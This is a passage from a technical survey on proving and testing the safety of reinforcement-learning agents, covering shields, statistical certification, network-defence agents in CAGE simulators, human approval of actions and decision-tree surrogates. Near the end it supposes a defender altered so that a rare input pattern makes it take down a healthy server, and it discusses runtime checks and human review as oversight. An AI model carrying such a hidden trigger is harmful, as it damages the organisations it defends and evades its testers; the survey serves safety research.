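This bound can be proved by freezing each run as soon as it reaches harm. The average of V still never rises, so after n steps it is at most V(x₀). V is at least 1 in every run that has reached harm and at least 0 in all the others, so its average is at least the probability of harm within n steps. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀) for every n, so the probability of ever reaching harm is also at most V(x₀). An invariant S is the special case in which V is 0 inside S and 1 outside.

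For example, let the gap between two cars grow by a metre with probability 2/3 each second and shrink by a metre with probability 1/3, and let them collide when the gap is zero. Take V(g) = 2⁻ᵍ for a gap of g metres. Its average after one step is

(2/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵍ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵍ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵍ,

so V does not rise. Starting from 20 metres, the probability of ever colliding is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, however long the cars drive.

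The bound is useful here because the risk per step tends to fall over time. If every step carries at least some fixed risk r, the probability of n steps without harm is at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so harm is eventually certain. The lane-keeping car in normally distributed wind has this problem, because every step has a tiny chance of a huge gust. In such cases the verifier can let V rise by up to c per step on average, but this only bounds the probability of harm within n steps, by V(x₀) + cn. Defenders of computer networks face a similar difficulty, since an intruder can keep trying.

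### Agents with memory

Some policies use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. An action can then depend on a long sequence of observations, each of which may be ordinary on its own, so an invariant must cover the memory as well as the environment. An earlier method replaced the recurrent network with one copy for each time step, so the problem grew with the horizon.

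Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, compute the set of possible memory values after each step from the set for the previous step. They express the problem as linear constraints with on-off variables for the ReLU units, so standard software can solve it. The method correctly decides whether the property holds over a fixed number of steps, provided that such constraints describe the environment exactly.

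To prove safety over unlimited time, Hosseini and Lomuscio propose what they describe as the first sound algorithm for such agents, meaning that whenever it reports safety, the system is safe. It takes a set C of safe environment states, computes all the actions the agent might take while the environment stays in C, and checks that none of them can lead out of C. As written, the check combines every action with every state in C, like the crude verifier above. For the windless lane-keeping car, with C from −1 to 1, it would fail because it would consider a movement of +0.5 at x = 1, which the policy never makes there. The three-page paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often this matters or how large a network the method can handle.

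### Replacing unsafe actions

When a policy fails verification, an operator may still be able to use it with a shield, a separate program that replaces unsafe actions during a run. The cruise control's failsafe is a simple hand-written shield.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games. They enumerated every run that each of six trained agents could produce from a game's random starting variations. All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Some agents satisfied difficult properties such as never dying, but many violations were of rules that need no foresight, such as not walking out of bounds.

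Their shield uses the game's emulator to enumerate what could happen over a limited number of steps. It then chooses the agent's highest-rated action among those whose continuations are all safe. With the shield, every agent satisfied all the properties that need little foresight, and the shield also repaired some harder ones. Because the emulator is an exact model of the game, the shield's predictions are correct within the lookahead, but they guarantee nothing beyond it. For example, the car that needs 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second covers only about 60 metres in two seconds, so a two-second lookahead would detect a crash with a stationary obstacle too late for braking to prevent it.

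Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used shields built from logical rules that must hold at every step. They trained over 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. The verifier considers each input in isolation, so this result alone does not prove that an agent can reach the unsafe ones. But in further runs without a shield, the same agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are shares of episodes, an agent was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision.

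The shield prevented all of these collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of actions, but it multiplied computing time by 31 to 40. Corsi and colleagues therefore tried to switch it off wherever the policy was already safe. A sampling procedure divides the inputs into regions that appear safe or unsafe, and a formal verifier checks the ones that appear safe. The shield runs only outside the regions verified as safe. Verification took about two hours per policy, and computing time during a run fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded agent.

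In the second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the factor fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. But to save time, the team skipped formal verification there and relied on the sampling procedure. A region that appears safe could therefore still contain a sliver like the lane-keeping car's, and the shield would be off there.

### Certifying starting states by sampling

When a system is too complicated for a proof, a tester can use a simplified model to compute a supposedly safe set of starting states, then test that set in a more accurate simulator. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a starting state drawn from such a set leads to failure.

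They first learn roughly where in the set the failures lie. They then draw a share α of the starts from that region and the rest from the test distribution, so no start can have an importance weight above W = 1/(1 − α). In the earlier gust example, by contrast, a failure from the missed side carried a weight of around a billion. After N runs, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

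Z + √(2v ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average of the weighted failures and v is their sample variance. The bound remains valid even if the learned region misses a failure mode.

One test used a starting set computed for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. About 0.85% of starts led to a collision within 10 seconds, and the new bound approached this rate faster than a bound from ordinary random testing. In another test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights for 5 seconds. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing and a true value of about 1.37%.

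These failures are not very rare. The formula helps less with rarer ones, because its last term remains even if no run fails. At 95% confidence that term is about 8.6W/N, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of 3/N for random testing. To establish a bound of 10⁻⁸ with α = 0.5, a tester would need 1.7 billion runs without a failure, nearly six times as many as with random testing. The certificate also covers only the tested horizon, and a small bound on the failure probability still allows a narrow region of starting states that lead to failure.

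### What a proof depends on

A proof applies to the real system only if the model includes everything the environment can do. In the braking test, for example, a set computed for good brakes contained starting states that led to collisions with weaker brakes. Guo, Lee and colleagues write in *RAVE* that earlier verification methods require a known rule for how states change and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. Both conditions may fail in real environments, so *RAVE* proposes approximations for these cases.

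The verifier also needs a formal definition of harm, which can mistakenly include acceptable behaviour or leave out harmful behaviour. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advice when the intruder was distant and much slower. It could in 35 of the 36 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. Leaving out a harm is more dangerous, because the proof then does not rule it out.

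Rounding errors can undermine a proof too. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The program restored its equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded 10⁻⁶, ten times the width of the lane-keeping car's sliver. Bak and Tran avoid such errors in analysing the network by running it on each rounded input instead of solving equations about it.

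Finally, the network must be small enough to analyse. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify large language models at all. Verifying a small surrogate is easier, but the result applies to the original policy only where the two agree.

### Arbitrary agents and unlimited time

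No general method can decide, for every agent, whether it will stay safe forever. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows this for agents that an attacker may have modified in any way. For any computer program, an attacker could build an agent that runs the program, causes a catastrophe if it finishes, and otherwise stays idle. A procedure that could decide whether any given agent will ever cause a catastrophe could therefore also decide whether any given program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can solve for every program. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite a similar result for neural agents without memory, when the safety properties being checked can describe how events may unfold over unlimited time.

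These results do not rule out proofs about particular agents, such as the lane-keeping car. Also, the halting problem is undecidable only for programs with unlimited memory. If the agent and its modelled environment together have finitely many states, a computer could in principle search them all, though there may be too many to search in practice.

Nayebi claims that, with a fixed horizon, a verifier using randomised computation can efficiently certify that the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. The claim seems too strong as stated. Suppose the environment produces 300 random bits and the agent misbehaves exactly when they solve a certain logical puzzle. To certify a probability of zero, the verifier would have to establish that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for every such puzzle. Random runs can efficiently distinguish an agent that never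 misbehaves within the horizon from one that does so with probability at least 1 in 1,000. Checking every possible run would show whether the probability is exactly zero, but the number of runs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

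## Network-defence agents: guarantees for an agent that never stops running

A network-defence agent has to run for as long as the network exists, so even a tiny risk at each step can add up to a large one over the agent's working life. The standard tests of such agents last between 30 and 500 steps.

### What a network defender does

Many organisations automate part of their response to intrusions with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known attack pattern appears. A learned defender would choose its own responses. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. The evidence on learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent on live intrusions into a working network.

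The most widely used simulator belongs to the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that won the first challenge. The simulated network had nine user machines and four servers in three subnets. The attacker started on a user machine from which the defender could not remove it, and tried to reach and disrupt an operational server. At each step the agent observed 52 bits, four per machine, recording whether the attacker had scanned or exploited that machine and how much access it had gained. The agent could then analyse a machine, stop malicious processes, restore the machine to an earlier clean state, monitor traffic or set up a decoy. Agents in other simulators can also isolate machines and block addresses.

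These actions can themselves do harm. Restoring a healthy server interrupts its users, and blocking the wrong connection can cut off a working service. The first challenge therefore deducted 1 point for each restored machine. It also deducted 10 points for disruption of the operational server. For each step that the attacker had administrator access, it deducted 0.1 points per affected ordinary machine and 1 point per affected server. A tester has to define the harm done by the agent as well as by the attacker, because an agent that isolated every machine would stop the intruder but also shut down the organisation.

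The organisers ran each entry for 1,000 episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps against each of three attackers, one of which did nothing. In the fourth challenge, a team of agents defends a larger network, and its score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a defender completes 1,000 episodes of 100 steps without any harm. By the rule of three, those 100,000 clean steps give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability per step. If the agent acts once a second once deployed, a policy at this bound would fail after about nine hours on average. The table shows how a constant risk per step accumulates at that speed, or 31.5 million steps a year.

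| Risk per step | Failure within a day | Within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 93% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9% | 96% | Almost certain |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.009% | 3.1% | 27% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a failure during a whole deployment is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 times as many failure-free steps as the deployment will have. Ten years of use would require 3,000 years of simulated operation, and no test is long enough for a deployment that never ends.

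A constant risk makes failure certain eventually, but a falling risk need not. Let pₜ be the probability of harm at step t, given that no harm has occurred before. The probability of n steps without harm is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If no pₜ equals 1, this product stays above some positive number forever exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is finite. A risk of 3.1% in the first year that halves every year meets this condition, and the total risk never exceeds about 6%. A risk of 0.001/t at step t does not meet it. With one-second steps, the total risk is only 1.8% after a year, but it eventually approaches 100%.

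The product doesn't depend on an assumption of independence, because each pₜ already takes the past into account. Independence matters when a tester replaces the pₜ with an average failure rate. If 3.1% of trained policies have a fault that always causes a failure within a year, and the rest have none, the first year looks the same as it would if every policy had a constant risk of 3.1% a year. After ten years, still only 3.1% of the policies have failed, whereas the constant risk would have caused 27% to fail.

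Dependence also weakens the original bound. The 100 steps of an episode share one attacker and one course of events, so the tester has only 1,000 independent observations, which support a bound of 0.3% per episode. Converting this to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per step assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the episode and stays the same after step 100. Neither assumption has to hold. Foley and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers in 2020 spent a median of 24 days inside a network before anyone noticed them. That is about two million one-second steps, and a test that resets the network after 100 steps can never reach the rest. An intruder who learns from failed attempts can also make pₜ rise.

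### Late harm in the training objective

Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so harm far in the future has little effect on what the agent optimises. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, harm 1,000 steps ahead has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. One step of disruption to the operational server, which carries a 10-point penalty, then counts as about 0.0004 points. If restoring a machine carries an immediate 1-point penalty, an agent that maximises discounted reward should not restore it just to prevent one step of disruption more than 229 steps later. At one step per second, 229 steps take less than four minutes.

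The discounted total also gives little weight to rare harm. If a harm with penalty L has a constant probability r at each step, it reduces the total by about rL/(1 − γ). With r = 10⁻⁹ and γ = 0.99, a disaster with a penalty of a million points reduces the total by 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for one restore, although the disaster is certain to happen eventually.

A designer can raise γ, but it must be within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to give harm a year ahead even half the weight of immediate harm. The agent would then have to learn the value of its actions from rewards summed over tens of millions of steps. If the agent instead maximises the average reward per step, a single loss in an endless run averages out to zero unless its effects last. Whatever the objective, an agent that trains on 100-step episodes never experiences what its actions lead to after step 100.

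### Why an invariant is hard to state

An invariant, a set of harmless states that the system cannot leave, would remove the need to add up small risks. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) describes several obstacles to training network defenders that also make an invariant hard to find.

Machines constantly join and leave a network, which changes the set of possible states. The agent's neural network usually has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a new machine or a new defensive action can require complete retraining. Proofs and test results for the old weights then don't apply to the retrained agent.

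Attackers change their methods, so a new technique can break the guarantee if the verifier's model of the attacker lists only known ones. If the model instead allows the attacker to take over any machine at any moment, no useful set of states meets the conditions.

The hardest obstacle may be that the defender does not observe the true state. By default, the simulator for the second CAGE challenge shows the defender every action the attacker takes. Oesch and colleagues replaced this with detection rates they considered realistic, including 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. When so many events go undetected, a clean network and a compromised one can produce the same history of observations, and the policy then responds to both in the same way. The invariant would have to include both networks, and the response would have to be safe in both. An agent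 could restore machines regularly without waiting for alerts, but this would interrupt legitimate work each time.

### What the scores leave out

Foley and colleagues' winning agent averaged −8.09 points over 100 steps against the stronger attacker. Since each step of disruption to the operational server carries a 10-point penalty, they conclude that on average the server is never compromised. The average cannot establish this, because ten steps of disruption in one episode out of 100 would lower it by only one point.

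Scores also depend heavily on the attacker. Foley and colleagues first trained two defenders, each against a different attacker. The first defender scored −10.80 against the attacker it had trained on, which knew the network's layout, and −61.05 against one that had to explore. The second scored −7.06 against the exploring attacker, which it had trained on, and −38.52 against the one that knew the layout. They then combined the defenders using a controller that switches between them. It did well against both attackers, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a third. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the entries to the second challenge, also found that defenders' strategies varied with the attacker's.

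Rice and colleagues tested the fourth challenge's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a new attacker. They kept the standard attacker's actions but changed by hand how often it chose each one, so that it gained control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843. Unlike the adversarial policies trained against Go programs, this attacker was not optimised, so these scores are unlikely to be the worst possible.

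The scores are noisy even when the attacker is fixed. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and repeated evaluations of the same policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points, more than the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

### Reward design and the worst episodes

Most simulators score a defender using a detailed list of penalties like the one in the first CAGE challenge. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, suspected that such lists push agents towards riskier behaviour, because they assign somewhat arbitrary values to actions and outcomes. They compared these lists with sparse rewards, which give a point only in a few situations. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

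Bates and colleagues measure harm as the maximum number of machines compromised at any one time during a step. Simulators usually count compromised machines only at the end of a step, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step. The table gives the main results for Yawning Titan, a simple simulator run with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and for MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge. The last column is the average over the worst 5% of episodes.

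| Reward in training | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is clean or nearly so | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Detailed penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards for a clean network produce better defenders with less risk. The Yawning Titan results support this, including those for the worst 5% of episodes. In MiniCAGE, however, agents with sparse rewards were slightly better on average but clearly worse in their worst episodes. They let the attacker gain high-level access to important machines far less often, but the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times under detailed penalties. Which reward is safer therefore depends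 on which harm matters more.

Both rates are also very high for an agent that runs continuously. At one step per second, a disruption rate of 0.03 per 100 steps means one disruption about every 55 minutes. The worst 5% of episodes are fairly common, so this measure gives little information about a failure that happens once in a million episodes.

The reward of −1 for the worst outcome did so badly because it provides less to learn from as the agent improves, the same shortage of failures that Uesato and colleagues faced with their humanoid. Results also depended on the order of moves, although real attackers don't take turns. In a network of 50 machines, agents rewarded for a clean network held the attacker to an average of 0.90 machines when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random in both training and testing, the average rose to 27, but the best of the 25 agents averaged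 0.94.

### Training attackers and defenders against each other

A defender that has trained against a few fixed attackers may fail against the next one. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, address this with the double oracle algorithm, which builds up a collection of policies for each side:

1. Play every attacker in the collection against every defender and record the average results.
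2. Compute an equilibrium, which is a pair of random mixtures, one of attackers and one of defenders, such that neither side can do better by choosing differently from its own collection.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add each new policy that does better than the existing mixture, and repeat until neither side improves.

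If each side has finitely many possible policies and each new policy is always a best response, the mixtures converge to an equilibrium of the whole game. But *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) points out that there are far too many policies to search for the best response. Reinforcement learning is used to find an approximate one, as in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), and the guarantee no longer applies. Palmer and colleagues add rewards that speed up this training without changing which policy is best. They also train several kinds of learner in each round, so that the result depends less on the weaknesses of any one.

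*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for a framework of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems. It measures exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best response that training can find. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in the second CAGE challenge, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in another simulator, PrimAITE. Miles treats a value of zero or less as the desired outcome, because it means the attacker has found no better response.

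A negative value also means that the search for an attack fell short. An attacker can always keep its current methods and gain zero, so true exploitability is never below zero. At −12.50, the newly trained attacker was 12.5 points worse than one already available. The defender may well have become harder to beat, but this result doesn't measure how much a stronger attacker would gain. One of the Go adversaries made little progress for a long time before it found a winning strategy. Even an exact equilibrium would limit only the defender's average loss, and an average can hide rare disasters, as described earlier.

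### Checking actions with a logical solver

An operator can also block harmful actions regardless of what the policy has learned. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) combines a learned defender with a solver, a program that checks whether an action can satisfy a list of logical and numerical requirements. The agent protects simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, such as those in a power grid. It decides how many anomaly detectors to run and how suspicious a device must look before the agent wipes and reinstalls it.

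Before each action, the solver checks that the detectors' expected energy use stays within a limit and that every device keeps a minimum number of detectors. If the action fails the check, the agent receives a penalty and has to propose another action before anything happens on the network. Adding this check, a kind of shield, raised the average reward by 17% to 70% in the larger network, depending on the attacker.

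Other requirements can be checked only after the action has run. These include limits on the energy actually used and on the losses from reinstalling healthy devices. The agent can't avoid such losses entirely, because it can only confirm whether a device was compromised by reinstalling it. The design can only penalise violations of these requirements afterwards, although Dutta and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing that the agent meets all requirements. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the most characteristic harm of a network defender, which is taking a healthy machine out of service.

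The trained agent defeated the attackers in 99% of cases, and the attackers reached their goal of controlling half of the devices in far fewer than 1%. If their true success rate were 0.1% per attack, with one attack a day, at least one attack would more likely than not succeed within two years.

### Learning from an advisor who cannot remove the danger

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proved a result about a danger that can cause a catastrophe at any step until someone removes it. At each step, her agent either acts or lets an advisor, such as a human, act instead. The agent does not know which of a finite list of environments it is in. States are safe, dangerous or corrupt, where corrupt means that the catastrophe has happened. The best policy takes τ steps on average to get from a dangerous state to a safe one.

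An earlier version of the theory assumed an advisor who never takes an action that loses long-term value. In a dangerous state every delay risks catastrophe, so such an advisor would have to remove the danger in the best possible way. Kosoy wanted a guarantee for an agent that can prevent catastrophes its advisor can't. Her new theorem therefore lets the advisor lose some value in dangerous states, at a rate of about δ per step, which is also roughly the rate of catastrophes there. Apart from these lapses, the advisor must avoid corrupt states and choose the best action with at least some fixed probability. In safe states the advisor must still not lose any long-term value.

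In a simplified form of Kosoy's example, a code of n binary digits switches off the danger and a wrong code causes the catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes digits at random but almost always recognises whether a finished code is right. Kosoy sets δ to about n⁻⁵. For n = 50, the advisor would need around 10¹⁵ steps to find the code, but the catastrophe would come after about 300 million steps. The agent picks a code from a fixed list of candidates according to its current beliefs, tries to enter it, and leaves risky decisions to the advisor. As n grows, the probability of catastrophe approaches 0 for the agent and 1 for the advisor.

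In general, on a scale where the best possible value is at most 1, the agent loses at most an amount of order

δτ^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4)

compared with the best policy. This simplified form applies when the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is much longer than both τ and the average time between catastrophes, 1/δ.

With δ fixed, a horizon ten times as long makes the bound 5.6 times as large, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The result therefore requires δ to shrink as the horizon grows. Even then, the bound falls very slowly. It reaches 1% only at a horizon of 10¹² minutes, or nearly two million years, if all omitted constants are 1, a danger takes a minute to remove, and an unremoved danger would cause ten catastrophes per horizon on average. In the example with n = 50, the bound is about 38%.

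A more important limit for networks is Kosoy's assumption that good actions in a safe state never lead back to danger. Under that assumption, the agent has to remove the danger only once, but a network stays exposed to new intruders no matter how many the defender has removed. If every state is dangerous in her sense, no policy can reach safety and the theorem does not apply.

### Resets, retests and human approval

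No network lasts forever, so an operator who plans to replace the agent after ten years needs a low total risk only over that period. A low enough constant failure rate provides this. Accepting that risk is reasonable if the operator can recover from a failure, for example by restoring backups, but testing can't practically establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹¹ per step.

If a verifier proves that no harm can occur within 1,000 steps of a set of starting states, an operator can keep the system safe indefinitely by resetting it to one of those states before each 1,000 steps are up. With only a statistical bound, the risk still adds up over successive periods. A bound of 0.3% per 100-step period is useless when a year contains more than 300,000 such periods. Resets are also harder on a real network than in a simulator. Oesch and colleagues consider it impossible to reset a real network for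 each round of training because reconfiguration takes too long. Reinstalling machines in rotation would remove hidden intruders, but the intruders would keep any passwords and data they had already stolen.

Retesting can find faults that appear as the network changes, but the tests would have to become more demanding every year to keep the total risk within a fixed limit. Suppose an operator limits the total risk to 1% by allowing 0.5% in the first year and halving that allowance each year. By the rule of three, the first year requires 600 years of simulated operation without a failure, and the tenth requires more than 300,000.

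Runtime constraints avoid this growth for any harm that a check can recognise in advance, such as disconnecting a server on a protected list. But a check on the agent's actions cannot prevent harm that comes from doing too little. A correction may also fail to take effect. For example, the simulator for the fourth CAGE challenge silently discards any order sent to an agent still carrying out its previous action. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that could override the defenders. When it waited until an agent was free, scores improved by 25 to 28 points per episode against the standard attacker, and by 173 and 316 points against the more damaging one.

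If a human had to approve each action and stopped 99 out of 100 harmful ones, a risk of 10⁻⁹ per step would fall to 10⁻¹¹, and the ten-year total from 27% to 0.3%. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, but both rely on the same alerts, so a false alert that leads the agent to isolate a healthy server may also convince the reviewer. Nobody can review an action every second, so the operator would have to reserve approval for the most disruptive actions, such as isolating a server. These are often urgent, and an intruder can spread to other machines within minutes while the agent waits for approval.

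## Decision trees and policy summaries: what an approximate explanation covers

Researchers build surrogates, simpler models that imitate a policy, for two reasons. A reviewer who approves the actions of an agent defending a computer network would decide better with some idea of how the agent chooses them, and verification tools can handle simple rules more easily than large neural networks. Findings about a surrogate apply to the policy only where the two behave alike, which researchers usually check by sampling.

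### Copying a policy into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as whether the gap ahead is below 20 metres. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which names an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turned networks into such trees with an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats three steps:

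1. Let the current tree control the system, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states.
3. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds, and train a new tree on all of them.

This is Ross and colleagues' remedy for copying errors, with the network as the expert. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an example of these errors in cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The tree's actions closely matched the network's on recorded states, but when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right.

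VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. Let V(s) be the total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. VIPER samples each state for training in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the reward lost by taking the worst first action there.

An example adapted from Bastani and colleagues shows why this helps. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A door one step before the left end leads to a prize of 300, and the right end holds a prize of 299.5. The network walks left and takes the door. A tree that always walks left agrees with the network on 99 of the 100 steps it takes, but misses the door and earns nothing. A tree that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but earns only half a point less. Fidelity, the share of states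 on which the tree and the network choose the same action, therefore ranks the worse tree higher.

With this weighting, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 nodes without it. Small trees are also quick to verify. Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds per state to compute how far an input could move before the tree changed its action. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

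### What a proof about the tree covers

In a simplified version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree achieved a perfect score, but a solver found a way for it to lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. Bastani and colleagues corrected this by adding one question to the tree, then proved that the new tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length because the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within a fixed number of steps, and the same argument then applies again.

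The solver found a fault in the tree that the original network did not have. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the network has other faults, so neither the tree's failure nor the later proof established whether the network was safe.

Their cart-pole proof covered only the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six cart-pole policies over more steps. Three were VIPER trees and three were trained directly as trees by reinforcement learning. All six had nearly perfect average scores and passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. One VIPER tree failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. So even a policy simple enough to write out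 as a list of questions can have a rare input region that ordinary tests miss.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree and some representative states from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked them to predict the tree's action. A correct prediction shows that a person can follow the tree in states like these, but it isn't evidence of how the policy it approximates acts in unusual states.

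### Which inputs matter to a network defender

A less ambitious kind of explanation measures how much each input affects a policy's behaviour. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this to defenders for the second CAGE challenge, successors to the agent that won the first. They wanted to find out whether the agents were defending the network or scoring well through some unintended side effect.

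They divided what the agents observe into three groups: which machines the attacker has scanned, what access the attacker has gained, and whether the defender's last action succeeded. They then ran an ablation study, removing one group at a time and measuring how far the score fell. With all three groups, the defender trained against the exploring attacker averaged about −18 points over 100 steps. It averaged −45 without information about scans and −781 without information about access. They also computed SHAP values, which measure each input's average effect on the output across different combinations of the other inputs. Access had the largest effect for all three defenders they examined, followed by scans.

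Foley and colleagues conclude that the agents are aware they need to remove attackers from machines. Their results show that good scores depend on knowing where the attacker is, which is evidence against the worry that the agents ignore it. But these results describe behaviour in ordinary episodes against the attacker each agent had trained on. One defender averaged −13 against the attacker it had trained on, the best and most consistent result of the three, but −270 against the other attacker, and its importance scores did not reveal this weakness.

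Rare behaviour is even harder to see in such scores. Suppose someone altered a defender so that one pattern of its 52 input bits made it take down a healthy server. If the pattern came up in one episode in a million, 1,000 test episodes would almost certainly not contain it, and the ablation results and SHAP values for those episodes would be the same as before. SHAP could explain the harmful action if the tester supplied the triggering observation, but a tester who had that observation would already have found the problem.

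Explanations were more useful to the team in designing the system. Diagrams of the attackers' opening moves showed that only the exploring attacker scans two different machines within its first four steps. A controller using only this rule chose the right defender in all 1,000 test episodes, whereas the earlier learned controller never identified the exploring attacker that early. Because the rule is easy to read, its weakness is also easy to see. The controller decides only once per episode, so an attacker who scanned one machine, waited and then explored would face the wrong defender for the rest of the episode.

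Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, criticise such work for explaining policies only after training and for using attackers that follow fixed rules. They train attackers by reinforcement learning and record how the estimated value of each action changes during training. They found, for instance, that replaying surprising experiences more often, which is meant to speed up learning, can worsen learning in large networks. Tracking these values can reveal unstable training before the scores do, but the records cover only situations that training reached.

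### How far agreement carries

A surrogate may agree with the policy almost everywhere and still not be good enough for a safety check. If both are deterministic, start in the same state and face the same random events, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. Therefore, if one ends in harm and the other does not, they must have disagreed at some step.

Let d be the average probability of disagreement per step, on the states the policy visits over T steps. The probability of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is Td. So

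|P(policy causes harm) − P(surrogate causes harm)| ≤ Td.

With a fidelity of 99.9%, d is 0.001 and the bound over 1,000 steps is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A bound of 1% over the same number of steps requires d to be at most 10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent states with no disagreements.

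A tester could instead test the policy directly. Showing that it causes harm in at most 1% of episodes takes 300 harmless episodes, which at 1,000 steps each also contain 300,000 steps. In general, both approaches need about 3T/b steps for a bound of b. Testing the surrogate may take more, because states from the same episode are not independent. The tester can avoid that problem by checking whole episodes, and 300 episodes without any disagreement between the surrogate and the policy would be enough. But if those episodes also end without harm, they already establish the 1% bound for the policy without the surrogate.

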